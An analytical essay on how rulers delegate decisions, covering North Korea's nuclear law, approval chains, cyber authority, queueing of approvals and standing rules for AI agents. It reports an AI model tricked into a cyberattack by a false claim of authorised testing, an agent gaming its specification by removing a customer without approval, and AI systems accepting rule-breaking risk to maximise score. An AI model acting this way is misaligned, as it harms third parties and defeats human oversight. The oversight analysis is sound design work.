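North Korea's Kim Jong Un is the clearest recent case of a ruler who wants retaliation to be certain and does not trust his generals. Under a law of 8 September 2022, the country's nuclear forces obey only him. If an attack puts the command system "in danger", the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance.

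The condition is loose, since an attack can endanger a command system without destroying it or killing Kim. The law also lets Kim strike first. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five situations in which he may do so, including an imminent attack on the leadership, even a non-nuclear one. Panda (2022) concludes in *North Korea's New Nuclear Law Drives Nail in the Coffin of Denuclearization* that the law widened the circumstances for nuclear use without fundamentally changing the country's strategy.

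"Automatically" probably means that officers would carry out an order Kim had prepared in advance, not that a computer would decide. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) interprets the clause this way, with officers launching whatever weapons are available from chosen sites at chosen targets. The law also sets up an organisation of Kim's appointees to assist him from decision to execution, so people remain involved. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* predicts that the organisation will have very little influence and warns of a higher risk of nuclear use by accident or miscalculation.

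Before the law appeared, the analysts who wrote for 38 North had worked out five ways in which Kim could arrange for a launch without him. Each has a cost for Kim:

| Arrangement | Who acts if Kim is cut off | Main cost to Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Officers carry out an order he prepared | No flexibility, and enemies gain a strong reason to target him |
| Devolution | A named successor decides | The successor may become a rival, or may choose not to retaliate |
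| Delegation | Officers settle the details of a strike he has already ordered | He may give the order too late, or too early |
| Pre-delegation | Officers decide, under conditions he set | A mistaken launch, and a hint that others can decide as well as he can |
| Hybrid | Officers decide for some short-range weapons only | The costs of delegation and pre-delegation, limited to a few units |

They judged that the law came closest to the automatic arrangement, and that this suited Kim, who had replaced his senior officers far more often than his father and grandfather had. Naming an heir would create a second centre of power. Giving generals a choice would require him to trust their judgment as well as their obedience.

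A successor who is free to choose and wants to survive might surrender when Kim would have wanted revenge, but might also refuse to fire on a false alarm. An order that leaves nothing to decide prevents both the surrender and the refusal. The 38 North analysts argue that a prepared order can deliver a single massive retaliation, but can't manage a limited nuclear strike or end a war.

The clause is meant to deter an attack on Kim himself. Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* notes that South Korea and the United States had rehearsed such attacks, and that North Korea is using the clause to warn them that killing Kim would not disarm the country. The clause can deter them only if they believe the order would get through. CSIS adds that automation at lower levels of command could make a crisis less stable.

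North Korea's revised constitution, which South Korea released in May 2026, gives Kim a second option. Article 89 puts him in command of the nuclear forces and lets him "delegate authority" to the state nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear authority. It links the change to fear of a strike on the leadership and to the spread of North Korean weapons across more sites and vehicles, where units could lose contact with the capital.

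38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) finds less that is new in the article, which it considers a public statement of existing plans, and traces the delegation back to the 2022 law. But 38 North's 2022 analysis found nothing in that law to suggest that anyone would inherit Kim's launch authority. The two readings are hard to reconcile, and the published wording doesn't show what officers' orders actually contain.

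Some press coverage in May also presented the automatic strike as a new rule, but the wording quoted in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* is nearly identical to that of the 2022 law. In the same article, the historian Andrei Lankov calls the US and Israeli attacks on Iran's leadership earlier in the year a "wake-up call" for North Korea. Those attacks may explain the renewed emphasis. At least on paper, Kim now has both an automatic rule and the option of human deputies.

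### One approver or several?

States also differ in how many people must agree to a launch when everyone is alive and reachable. Wellerstein compares their systems from public sources, which leave many details uncertain:

| State | Whose agreement an order needs |
|---|---|
| United States | The president |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister |
| India, Pakistan | Apparently the prime minister |
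| France | The president and the president's chief military aide, who each hold half of the codes |
| Russia | Two of three: president, defence minister, chief of the general staff |
| China | The heads of two civilian committees, who are the same person at present |
| Israel | Possibly the prime minister and a second minister |

It isn't clear whether Russia's president must always be one of the two. Lewis and Tertrais group Russia with France and the United States as states that leave the launch decision to one person.

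Adding people to a chain of approval can make it faster or slower. A substitute, whose yes is enough without the leader's, makes an answer more likely to arrive in time. A co-signer, whose yes the order needs as well as the leader's, makes it less likely. Suppose each official has a 90% chance of being reachable in time and, in a given crisis, a 1% chance of wrongly wanting to launch. If these chances are independent, the arrangements compare as follows:

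| Rule | An order can go out in time | A wrongful order goes out |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 90% | 1% |
| Either of two people | 99% | 2% |
| Both of two people | 81% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three people | 97% | 0.03% |

The last column assumes that everyone is reachable. Having a substitute helps with "always", while requiring a co-signer helps with "never". Requiring any two of three people to approve does well on both, which may be part of its appeal. But if the leader must be one of the two, the chance of an order in time falls from 97% to 89%, because no order can be given without the leader.

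Real officials are not independent of one another. One missile could kill all three if they were in the same building, and a minister who owes his job to the president may agree to anything. China is an extreme case because one man holds both posts, so its two-approval rule now requires only one person's consent. An autocrat can usually get around any co-signer by taking over the job or choosing who fills it.

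Wellerstein lists three arguments for a single approver: the decision may have to be very fast, an enemy could block an order that needs two people by killing either of them, and some people believe that such a decision needs one mind. Wellerstein finds some of these arguments stronger than others and considers sole authority dangerous, whoever holds it. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries doubt the resolve of states that decide collectively. One American proposal would require the president to get the agreement of the next two people in the line of succession, but would let the president decide alone if nobody could reach them in time.

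### Cyber operations

Feaver and Geers ask whether cyber commanders need authority in advance to respond to attacks, as nuclear commanders once did. They find three similarities between the two cases: attacks arrive fast, they often use new methods, and political leaders rarely understand the technology. If leaders had to order every response, an attack might end or change form before they understood what was happening.

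Even a commander with pre-delegated authority may be too slow to respond to a cyber attack. Nuclear commanders would probably have had some minutes of warning, but malicious code can do its damage before a commander has looked at the evidence. Feaver and Geers therefore think some automatic response will be inevitable in network defence. A large cyber attack on another country can take months or years to prepare, which gives a president plenty of time to approve it, so speed is a weak reason to delegate that decision.

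They also find two differences between missile and cyber attacks that count against giving commanders a free hand. The first is that the victim of a missile attack usually knows who fired, but the victim of a cyber attack may not. In 2008, malicious code got into US military networks through a flash drive plugged into a laptop in the Middle East. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency but could not be certain which one. The Pentagon banned flash drives throughout its forces, which worked equally well whoever was responsible, whereas a counterattack would have needed a target. The second difference is that a cyber counterattack may hit a bystander. The computer sending the code in 2008 might have belonged to a hospital.

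Cyber attacks have also done far less harm than a nuclear war would, and defenders can often reverse the damage. A president who would pre-delegate authority to prevent national destruction might not do so to protect a network. Feaver and Geers conclude that pre-delegation makes most sense for defence. Commanders could block an attack without knowing who was behind it, but should disrupt a foreign computer only when nothing else would stop grave harm.

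American policy has since moved further towards delegation. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the next year, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States. It exempted emergencies in which officials had no time to ask. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which allowed the president to delegate approval to the defense secretary for operations within set limits. That spared the military a long White House review of each one.

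The change was meant to speed up operations, and the military became more active afterwards. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, told the Senate in March 2021 that his forces had carried out more than two dozen operations to counter foreign threats to the 2020 election. Nobody outside government can say how much of this activity the new rule caused, because there is no published count of comparable operations under the 2012 directive and Congress had also widened the military's cyber powers in 2018. In 2022 the Biden administration reviewed the memorandum, and press reports indicated it would keep most of the Pentagon's authority. Because the memorandum is classified, outsiders can't tell exactly which operations still go to the president.

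### From one decision to thousands

Nuclear command is good evidence of what leaders do when a decision can't wait, but weak evidence of what they do when there are too many requests. Eisenhower gave his authorisation in May 1957, and the instructions were last revised almost three years later, in May 1960. The final document was 23 pages long and covered a single kind of decision, and Eisenhower had reviewed the drafts himself. A ruler would not have time to write equally careful conditions for bank account freezes, arrests, dismissals and power cuts.

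Eisenhower's delegation also left his daily authority intact, because the conditions for using it never arose. An AI system with standing permission to freeze accounts would use it every day, and each use would be a decision the ruler had not made. Because the nuclear conditions never arose, the record contains little evidence about how well such permissions work. American commanders held theirs for about twenty years without an unauthorised launch, but none of them had to judge in a real attack whether the conditions applied. The North Korean order and the Soviet crew have not been tested in war either.

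Fear of disloyalty may push a ruler towards automatic rules, as it seems to have done with Kim, but there are too few cases to establish a pattern. The Soviet leadership kept three officers in its system, and Kim has since written delegation into North Korea's constitution.

Cyber defence is closer to the ruler's problem with AI because it requires a huge number of decisions in little time. Feaver and Geers cite a 2011 estimate that antivirus companies collected more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day. At two minutes each, a single approver would need over 3,300 hours to review one day's samples. Software blocks such code without a president's approval, and a wrongly blocked file is easy to restore. Presidents have reserved their approval for operations that are few, slow to prepare and likely to provoke another state, and since 2018 they have been able to delegate some of these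 too.

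## Can rules written in advance replace approval in real time?

Software that blocks malicious code without asking a president is applying a standing rule. Somebody decided in advance what to block, and the software repeats that decision thousands of times a day. A usable rule needs a condition, a permitted action, limits of place, time and quantity, and a default for when the rule calls for a human answer and none comes. A rule for freezing bank accounts might look like this:

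| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | An account sends abroad more than €100,000 that it received the same day from a company under investigation |
| Permitted action | Freeze the account |
| Limits | Only in the border province, for 48 hours, at most 50 accounts a day, until 31 December |
| When to ask the ruler | The account belongs to a hospital or an embassy |
| Default | If the ruler does not answer within ten minutes, leave the account open |

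*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents, gives a worked example of a similar rule for an agent that buys supplies. When the agent tries to place an order of €50,000 or more, software holds the order and sends it to a manager. The manager has 600 seconds to approve, refuse or change it, and the software checks a changed order against the rules again. If the manager doesn't respond in time, the software refuses the order.

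Such a rule restrains an AI system only if the system can't ignore it. Besanson ranks the agent's instructions as the weakest place to put a rule and a separate system that the agent has to go through, such as a bank's payment gateway, as the strongest. Burak Oktenli's Modern War Institute article illustrates why with a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025. The attackers got an AI model to do most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations by telling it that this was an authorised defensive exercise. A payment gateway with a fixed limit would refuse any payment above that limit, whatever the model had been told.

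Penalising an AI system for breaking a rule is also weaker than blocking the action. Suppose a risky action brings a gain *G* if it goes well, but breaks the rule with probability ε and then costs the system a penalty *M*. Besanson shows that a system trying to maximise its expected score will take the risk whenever

ε < *G* / (*G* + *M*).

If the penalty for breaking a rule is 999 times the gain from an action, the system accepts any action with less than a one in a thousand chance of breaking the rule. A million actions a day, each with a one in two thousand chance, would break it about 500 times a day.

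### When no answer comes

The default matters most when the approver is overloaded. Suppose a ruler takes two minutes on average to review a request, and requests leave the queue if they are still unread after Besanson's ten-minute limit. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, about 8% expire unread at 24 requests an hour, and half do at 60 an hour. At the higher rate, the ruler answers thirty an hour without a break, and the default applies to the other thirty. Those thirty actions never happen if machines stop unless authorised, but all go ahead unreviewed if machines proceed unless stopped.

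Besanson and Oktenli both want high-stakes actions to stop if nobody approves them. Besanson argues that a rule letting actions through when no approver is free does nothing under load, when people need it most. Oktenli proposes a bounded pause that ends in an abort if no authorisation arrives.

Stopping is not always the safer choice, though. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *H* the harm a wrong action does, and *L* the loss if a right action doesn't happen. Without an answer, going ahead costs *p* × *H* on average and holding back costs (1 − *p*) × *L*. The machine should therefore hold back when

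*p* > *L* / (*H* + *L*).

In an air strike on a truck, a mistake might do 100 units of harm and a missed opportunity might do 5. The machine should then hold back if the chance of a mistake is above about 5%. Now suppose a ship's radar shows an object that could be either a missile about to kill 100 sailors or a friendly aircraft with two people on board. Counting only lives, the ship should hold fire only if the object is more than 98% likely to be the aircraft.

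An opponent can exploit a machine's default, whether it is to act or to stop. Oktenli warns that when machines act by default and people review at human speed, supervision becomes "a formality the enemy can plan around". But if machines stop unless authorised, an enemy can paralyse them by jamming the radio link. A ruler therefore has to choose a default for each kind of action, and may need a different one once communications fail.

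### Aegis and Patriot

Navies have relied on standing rules for decades because a missile skimming the waves may leave a crew less than a minute to respond. The US Navy's Aegis system tracks aircraft and missiles and guides interceptors towards them. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes how a ship's captain and crew write the rules it follows in advance, which the Navy calls *doctrine statements*. A statement might cover any object that approaches the ship above a certain speed, below a certain height and without a friendly identification signal. For each statement, the crew decides whether Aegis should warn them, prepare a shot for someone to approve, or fire by itself.

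In its most automatic setting, Aegis fires at anything that meets the active criteria unless someone intervenes. The crew can also block all launches with a single switch. So the captain doesn't approve each shot but still decides which criteria are active, where and when. The Soviet Perimeter system was similar in that a person had to switch it on.

Personal approval has also failed on the same kind of ship. In July 1988 the captain of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, approved an attack on what the crew took for a diving Iranian fighter. It was an airliner carrying 290 people, and the ship's own data showed it was climbing.

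The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground, shows how a rule written in advance can fail. On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path matched the stored criteria. A British board of inquiry found that those criteria covered missiles from around the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required.

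Other safeguards failed at the same time. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence. A person did approve the shot, but the crew were relying on the rule's classification of the object.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre, a missile that did not exist had appeared on the screen, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused it to fire.

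The Patriot's designers had prepared for large numbers of enemy missiles. A US Defense Science Board task force later counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during the campaign and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If a rule wrongly flagged one friendly flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. In a war with 9,000 missiles and few friendly flights, almost all of the same rule's alarms would be correct. The task force found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more control.

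### Limits and halts in electronic markets

No person can approve each order in a modern stock market, where trading programs send and cancel orders within thousandths of a second. US regulators therefore require brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. A broker sets limits on the price and size of an order and on the total money at risk, and software blocks any order that exceeds them.

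Exchanges add *circuit breakers*, which suspend trading after a large price movement. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for fifteen minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The rule returns decisions to humans when conditions become unusual, and the pause gives them time to work out what is happening. Even a very short halt can help. During the flash crash of 2010, prices steadied just after an automatic five-second pause in the main share-index futures contract.

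Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, shows what happens when limits are missing and intervention goes wrong. On 1 August 2012 it began using new software, which staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new program activated an old one that Knight had abandoned years before. The old program no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 212 customer orders led to about four million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

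Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these trades, but no software refused orders once the account exceeded it, so a person had to notice the problem. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When engineers did intervene, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old program started running on those as well.

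A ruler who relies on vetoing bad decisions could repeat both mistakes. If a fault would otherwise make machines freeze thousands of accounts, a cap of 50 freezes a day limits the damage before anyone wakes up. Without a cap, the ruler would have to notice the fault, find its cause and choose the right correction while the freezes continued.

### How governments sort the actions of AI agents

In 2026 several governments advised organisations to use standing rules for AI agents and to keep human approval for the riskier actions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It suggests human approval in four situations:

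- the stakes are high, as in medical or legal decisions;
- the action is irreversible, such as deleting data or making a payment;
- the agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median; or
- the user has asked to approve it, for example by setting a spending limit.

IMDA also advises refusing an action by default if the human supervisors are out of reach or no policy covers it.

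The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also ties approval to the stakes. Several AI agents should agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a human should also approve those with high stakes. When a situation is uncertain, agents should stop and ask. The guidance recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules and says agents must not change their own permissions. Security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued it jointly with Australia (CISA, 2026).

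Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI agents on 8 May. The policy, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make by itself. Users keep the final say over all three. The policy does not specify which decisions belong in each category.

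IMDA describes the detailed permission rules in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The agent reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent. But even permanent permission doesn't cover a suspicious variation of the command. If a user has allowed a command that downloads a page of documentation, and the agent later adds a step that writes a file, CodeBuddy can ask for permission again.

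### Why a stricter rule lengthens the queue

A ruler can regain control over individual cases by making a rule stricter, but must then decide each case the rule no longer settles. Suppose the ruler approves payments above €50,000, which arrive at 15 an hour and take two minutes each to review. The ruler is busy half the time, and requests wait two minutes on average. If halving the threshold doubles the number of payments above it, a threshold of €28,000 sends the ruler about 27 payments an hour, and the average wait rises to about 17 minutes. At €25,000, 30 payments arrive an hour, the ruler has no spare time, and the backlog tends to grow.

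Besanson concludes that an organisation can't decide what to escalate without also deciding how many people will answer. If answers take too long, a sole ruler can block the action outright or refuse any request that times out. Better planning helps a little, because an agent that knows the rules proposes fewer actions that need approval.

The threshold for sending a case to a human could also change with the length of the queue. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study a system that gives each case a risk score and sends the riskiest to human experts. They prove that, in their model, the system should send fewer cases as the backlog grows and more when the AI becomes less reliable. The two adjustments conflict if the AI gets worse while the experts are busy. Past a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no threshold can keep both errors and the queue under control.

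Rules that refer unusual cases to the ruler work well in a normal week, when few cases are unusual. But in the first hours of a coup or an epidemic, most cases may be unusual, and the rules then send much of the government's work back to one person.

A ruler also cannot make up for a poor rule by checking a sample of the AI's actions. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calculates the smallest share of an AI system's outputs that a reviewer must check to reach a given standard. If the system is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of its errors and the target is 80%, the reviewer must check at least 85% of the outputs. A ruler who sees 240 of a million actions checks 0.024%, so nearly all of the quality has to come from the rule and the system that applies it.

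### Cases the authors did not foresee

Nobody writing a rule can list every case in advance, and a machine can follow a rule exactly while defeating its purpose. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the agent's user had asked for, but the user had not approved it and the agent could not undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls such behaviour *specification gaming*.

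Better enforcement doesn't help when a rule omits a kind of harm. In Besanson's simulation, an agent that buys supplies never broke an absolute limit when the software tested the rule's conditions perfectly. But Besanson acknowledges that if the conditions leave out a kind of harm, the records will show perfect compliance even though the rule is wrong.

The best reply is to state a purpose broadly and let AI interpret it. A ruler could order machines to "freeze accounts that criminals are using to launder money" instead of listing amounts and destinations. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a compromise in which fixed rules limit what a group of agents may do, and the agents use their own reasoning within those limits to handle cases nobody listed. Software outside the agents enforces the limits, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agents' restraint.

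IMDA and Besanson differ on whether AI should also judge if an action exceeds a limit. IMDA thinks AI models can be the most effective safeguard where fixed rules can't easily define a risk, as with harmful content, which takes many forms. Besanson is suspicious of using a second language model to check whether an action is acceptable, because it can be as unpredictable as the first. They may both be right about different limits, since a counter is enough to enforce "no more than 50 freezes a day" but applying "don't humiliate an ally" takes judgement.

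The compromise means that fewer unforeseen cases go wrong, but it also changes who decides such cases. In contract economics, the *residual right of control* is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. The broader the ruler's instruction, the more of that right passes to the AI system that interprets it. A ruler can avoid this by having the system refuse to act in any case the rule doesn't clearly cover, but then some useful actions won't happen.

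### Harmless steps and clever opponents

If a rule checks each action separately, a series of permitted actions can do what the rule forbids. An agent that may not spend €200,000 without approval can make five payments of €40,000. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if a supplier sends five invoices for one order.

Running totals are a good way to limit quantities. A limit of €100,000 a day for each recipient would stop the third payment. Besanson would also restrict agents that work together to the permissions they all share, so that one can't use another to get round a limit. Other researchers have proposed rules that allow or block an agent's next action based on everything it has done so far.

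These methods work less well when the steps are of different kinds. Moving a guard unit, closing a road for repairs and restarting a telephone exchange may each be routine, but doing all three in the same hour could leave a palace undefended. A rule can forbid that combination if someone thinks of it beforehand, but with 100 kinds of routine action, there are 161,700 possible sets of three.

Opponents look for such gaps, and publishing a rule makes them easier to find. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people split their deposits to stay below that amount. In 1986, Congress made such splitting a crime. The new rule depends on the depositor's purpose, which is much harder for a machine to test than an amount.

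Even people who don't want to break a rule may change their behaviour because of it. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market twice in its first four days. As prices neared the limit, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The regulator then suspended the rule.

A ruler can make a rule harder to exploit by keeping its thresholds secret, changing them often or sending a random sample of permitted cases for review. But secrecy also makes it harder for honest people to obey the rule and for officials to notice that it has gone wrong. Eisenhower faced a version of this problem when he limited his nuclear instructions to a few readers.

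### Who writes the rules and keeps them current?

Writing rules takes far less of a ruler's time than approving every action, but it still takes more time than one person has. The US Code of Federal Regulations runs to more than 180,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading it once would take 6,000 hours, or 600 ten-hour days. That is much less than the nine years it would take to review one day's million actions, and the ruler would not have to repeat it every day. But working out what each page will do would take longer than reading it.

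Rules also go out of date. Besanson recommends that each one have an owner, a record of who approved it, a starting date and a history of changes, because otherwise it can drift from its purpose while machines keep applying it perfectly. If a ruler spends two hours a day on rules and each rule needs two hours of checking a year, they can maintain 365 rules but have no time left to write new ones.

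The ruler also needs accurate evidence of how the rules are working. Azevedo describes a problem called *masking*, in which people correct an AI system's mistakes and so hide how often it makes them. If a system is right in 67% of cases and clerks correct 70% of its errors, the ruler sees correct results 90% of the time. If the ruler then dismisses the clerks as unnecessary, accuracy falls to 67%.

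Experts can draft the rules and AI systems can test them on past cases, which would make the ruler's job much easier. The ruler would then approve proposed rules instead of proposed actions. But the ruler could rubber-stamp the rules too, which would leave much of the real authority with whoever drafted them. One misunderstood rule can also affect far more people than one misunderstood request.

### When is a rule a loss of power?

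A standing rule lets a ruler keep authority over a class of cases while giving up discretion over each one. For many classes, this increases the ruler's power. A ruler who personally approves 240 of a government's million daily actions controls very little of what it does, but a rule can cover all of them. Machines that apply the rule exactly may also leave less room for interpretation than the clerks and police officers who would otherwise carry it out.

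Rulers lose the most by replacing real-time approval with written rules when their power depends on making exceptions. An autocrat may reward a loyal businessman by ignoring his unpaid taxes and punish a rival by collecting every cent. A rule that treats both men alike removes this tool, at least until the autocrat steps in. The autocrat could write the exceptions into the rule, but would have to know in advance who will deserve a favour, and would leave a record of the favouritism. An elected leader loses much less if the law already requires equal treatment.

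The ruler also loses more when an act is irreversible, because repealing the rule won't undo it, and when there are many cases. If a rule governs a million actions a day and the ruler would have overruled only one in a thousand, it still produces 1,000 unwanted decisions a day. A ruler could easily tolerate that many unwanted parking fines, but 1,000 unwanted arrests could start an uprising.

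## Do human deputies remove the bottleneck, and at what price?

Human deputies can decide the cases that no rule settles. Suppose 100 such requests arrive each hour and each takes two minutes to review. A ruler working alone completes 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by 70 every hour. Three approvers complete 90 and still fall behind, but four can complete 120, which is enough to stop the backlog from growing.

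Besanson calculates the wait with the Erlang C formula, which covers several approvers who share one queue. If requests arrive at random and review times vary exponentially,

average wait = *P* / (*c* × μ − λ).

Here *c* is the number of approvers, μ is how many requests each can complete in an hour, λ is how many arrive in an hour, and *P* is the chance that a new request finds everyone busy. The workload *a* = λ / μ is the number of approvers that the requests would keep fully occupied, in this case 3.33. For four approvers,

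*P* = *X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *a*³/6 + *X*), where *X* = *a*⁴ / (24 × (1 − *a*/4)).

This gives a *P* of about 66%. The deputies have spare capacity for 20 requests an hour, so the average wait is 0.66/20 of an hour, or about two minutes. A fifth deputy would cut the average wait to 24 seconds.

The deputies have to share the queue to get this result. If each had a separate queue with a quarter of the requests, the average wait would be ten minutes, because requests would pile up at one desk while another deputy had nothing to do.

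Deputies can also work in shifts, so a request that arrives at three in the morning doesn't have to wait for the ruler to wake up. Keeping four desks open round the clock takes 17 people who each work forty hours a week.

Enough human deputies could review a million actions a day. A deputy who works an eight-hour shift at 80% load completes 192 two-minute reviews, so a million would take about 5,200 deputies on duty each day. Many countries employ more tax officials than that. A billion actions a day would take more than five million deputies. Adding deputies also wouldn't shorten each review, and two minutes is too slow to stop a missile that arrives in seconds.

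### Specialists and coordination

Deputies can specialise, which saves the time a sole approver loses switching between subjects. Suppose four specialists have separate queues but need only a minute and a half per review. The average request then waits two and a half minutes and gets an answer four minutes after it arrives, about as quickly as if four generalists shared a queue. But specialists can't easily help one another. If a border clash sends the defence specialist more than 40 requests an hour, that desk's backlog grows even if the other three are idle.

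Local knowledge can improve decisions as well as speed them up. A deputy in the border province may know that a company sends large sums abroad every September because it is a fruit exporter paying seasonal suppliers. The ruler could phone the province to find this out, but the call would take longer than the review.

Deputies also have to coordinate, which reduces these gains. If each of the four generalists spends an extra twenty seconds per request checking what colleagues have decided, they are busy 97% of the time and the average wait rises from two minutes to about twenty. A fifth deputy would cut the wait to about one minute, but would also be another colleague to consult. The number of pairs rises from six among four deputies to 190 in a group the size of Maven's 20-person targeting cell.

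Deputies who don't coordinate may give different answers to the same question. Suppose four deputies would approve 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of borderline requests. If an AI system can resubmit a refused request to each of them in turn, and their judgements are independent, at least one will approve it 99.8% of the time. A shared record of refusals would prevent this if the software can match a reworded request to the original.

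Deputies also refer difficult cases to the ruler. If they handle a million actions a day and refer one in a thousand, the ruler still receives 1,000 requests a day, about four times the 240 that one person can comfortably review.

### Stating the aim and leaving the means

Armies have a doctrine for this kind of delegation, called *mission command*. The leader tells subordinates what to achieve, why it matters and what they must not do, and they choose the method. The doctrine developed in the Prussian army in the nineteenth century, and the American and British armies later adopted it. A ruler might tell a deputy to stop criminal money from leaving the border province by the end of March, without closing any hospital's account or using force. The deputy would then decide which accounts to freeze and when. This leaves the deputy more choice than Eisenhower's nuclear instructions left his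 commanders, because the instructions listed the events that would permit a strike.

Mission command saves the ruler a lot of time. A ruler who spends an hour a week setting aims with each of ten deputies spends ten hours a week, compared with ten hours a day approving requests. Mission command also lets deputies respond to events the ruler did not foresee. In return, the ruler gives up the choice of means, and deputies will sometimes choose differently than the ruler would have.

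Delegation works only if deputies interpret the aim in compatible ways. Richard Farnell, a US Army officer, argues in a Modern War Institute article that teams can look at the same data and reach incompatible conclusions because they have different assumptions, incentives and authority. AI can then make them act on the disagreement faster. One deputy might think the order on criminal money is meant to protect tax revenue, and another that it is meant to cut off a smuggling gang's funds. The first would spare a company that pays its taxes, while the second would freeze its accounts.

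Farnell credits shared understanding for how quickly the American-led coalition dismantled Iraq's command network in 1991. He uses an invented crisis over a blockaded island chain to show how AI could weaken that understanding, so this part of the article is an argument, not a test. He advises agreeing on definitions, assumptions and limits before letting people act independently. Reaching that agreement takes time, but mostly before a crisis starts.

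### Leaders who kept the decision

President Lyndon Johnson kept control over which targets American aircraft could bomb in North Vietnam because he feared that a badly chosen one would bring China or the Soviet Union into the war. During Operation Rolling Thunder, from 1965 to 1968, he and a few advisers decided on many of the important fixed targets, such as bridges and fuel depots, at Tuesday lunches in the White House. No senior military officer attended regularly until late 1967.

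Even if the lunch took place every week, a target proposed at a random moment would have waited three and a half days on average for the next one. But Johnson personally approved only the most sensitive targets and gave general permission for the rest. Most flights were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots looked for trucks, trains and boats in areas that Washington had opened to them.

American commanders complained that the restrictions gave North Vietnam time to strengthen its air defences. In *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), the historian Mark Clodfelter doubts that freer bombing would have achieved much more in those years, because communist forces in the South fought infrequently and needed few supplies, by one American estimate only 34 tons a day from outside South Vietnam. Johnson's method slowed decisions, but whether it changed the outcome is much less clear. Johnson most wanted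 to keep China from openly entering the war, and it never did, though nobody can show that his caution was the reason.

Adolf Hitler's control of the German tank reserves in June 1944 caused a delay even though hardly any requests were waiting for him. His commanders in France disagreed about whether to keep tanks near the beaches or hold them back, so he split the tanks and kept several divisions under his own headquarters. Before dawn on 6 June, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt ordered two of these divisions towards Normandy and asked for approval. Headquarters told him to stop them. Hitler slept until late in the morning and, once awake, suspected that the landing was a diversion. The divisions got permission in mid-afternoon, about ten hours after Rundstedt had asked for it.

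Many historians doubt that a faster answer would have defeated the invasion. One of the two divisions was more than 100 kilometres from the beaches, Allied aircraft attacked tank columns on the roads, and naval guns could hit tanks that came near the coast. A third division, already close to Caen, did not need Hitler's permission, yet it did not launch its main attack until late afternoon. But the delay lost several hours of low cloud that might have hidden the tanks from aircraft. A deputy with authority to release the tanks could have used those hours, but might also have sent the tanks to the wrong place, since German commanders were unsure where the main landing would come.

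### Saddam Hussein's two armies

Iraq provides better evidence, because the same ruler tried both tight and looser control in one war. In *The Dictator's Army*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that authoritarian rulers who fear a coup tend to run their armies in ways that waste military power. These measures, known as *coup-proofing*, include promoting relatives, splitting the forces into rival organisations and preventing officers from talking to one another.

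Talmadge compares North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq, pairs of countries that fought each other and were alike in many ways. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), the thesis behind the book, examines how leaders in each country handled promotions, training, command and information. For each major battle, Talmadge asks whether units held together under fire, used basic tactics well and could coordinate complex operations. Talmadge also compares different units of the same army, and the same units at different times. This matters because a country's culture, wealth and type of government can't easily explain why one of its divisions fights much better than another.

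Saddam had good reason to fear his officers. Iraq's army had launched seven coups between 1936 and 1941, and his own party had taken power in 1968 with the help of officers it soon removed. One of his generals recalled him comparing the army to "a pet tiger". He gave the regular army, the Republican Guard and a party militia separate chains of command, so that plotters in one force would have to win over another or fight their way past it. He also reassigned officers often, before they could build a personal following.

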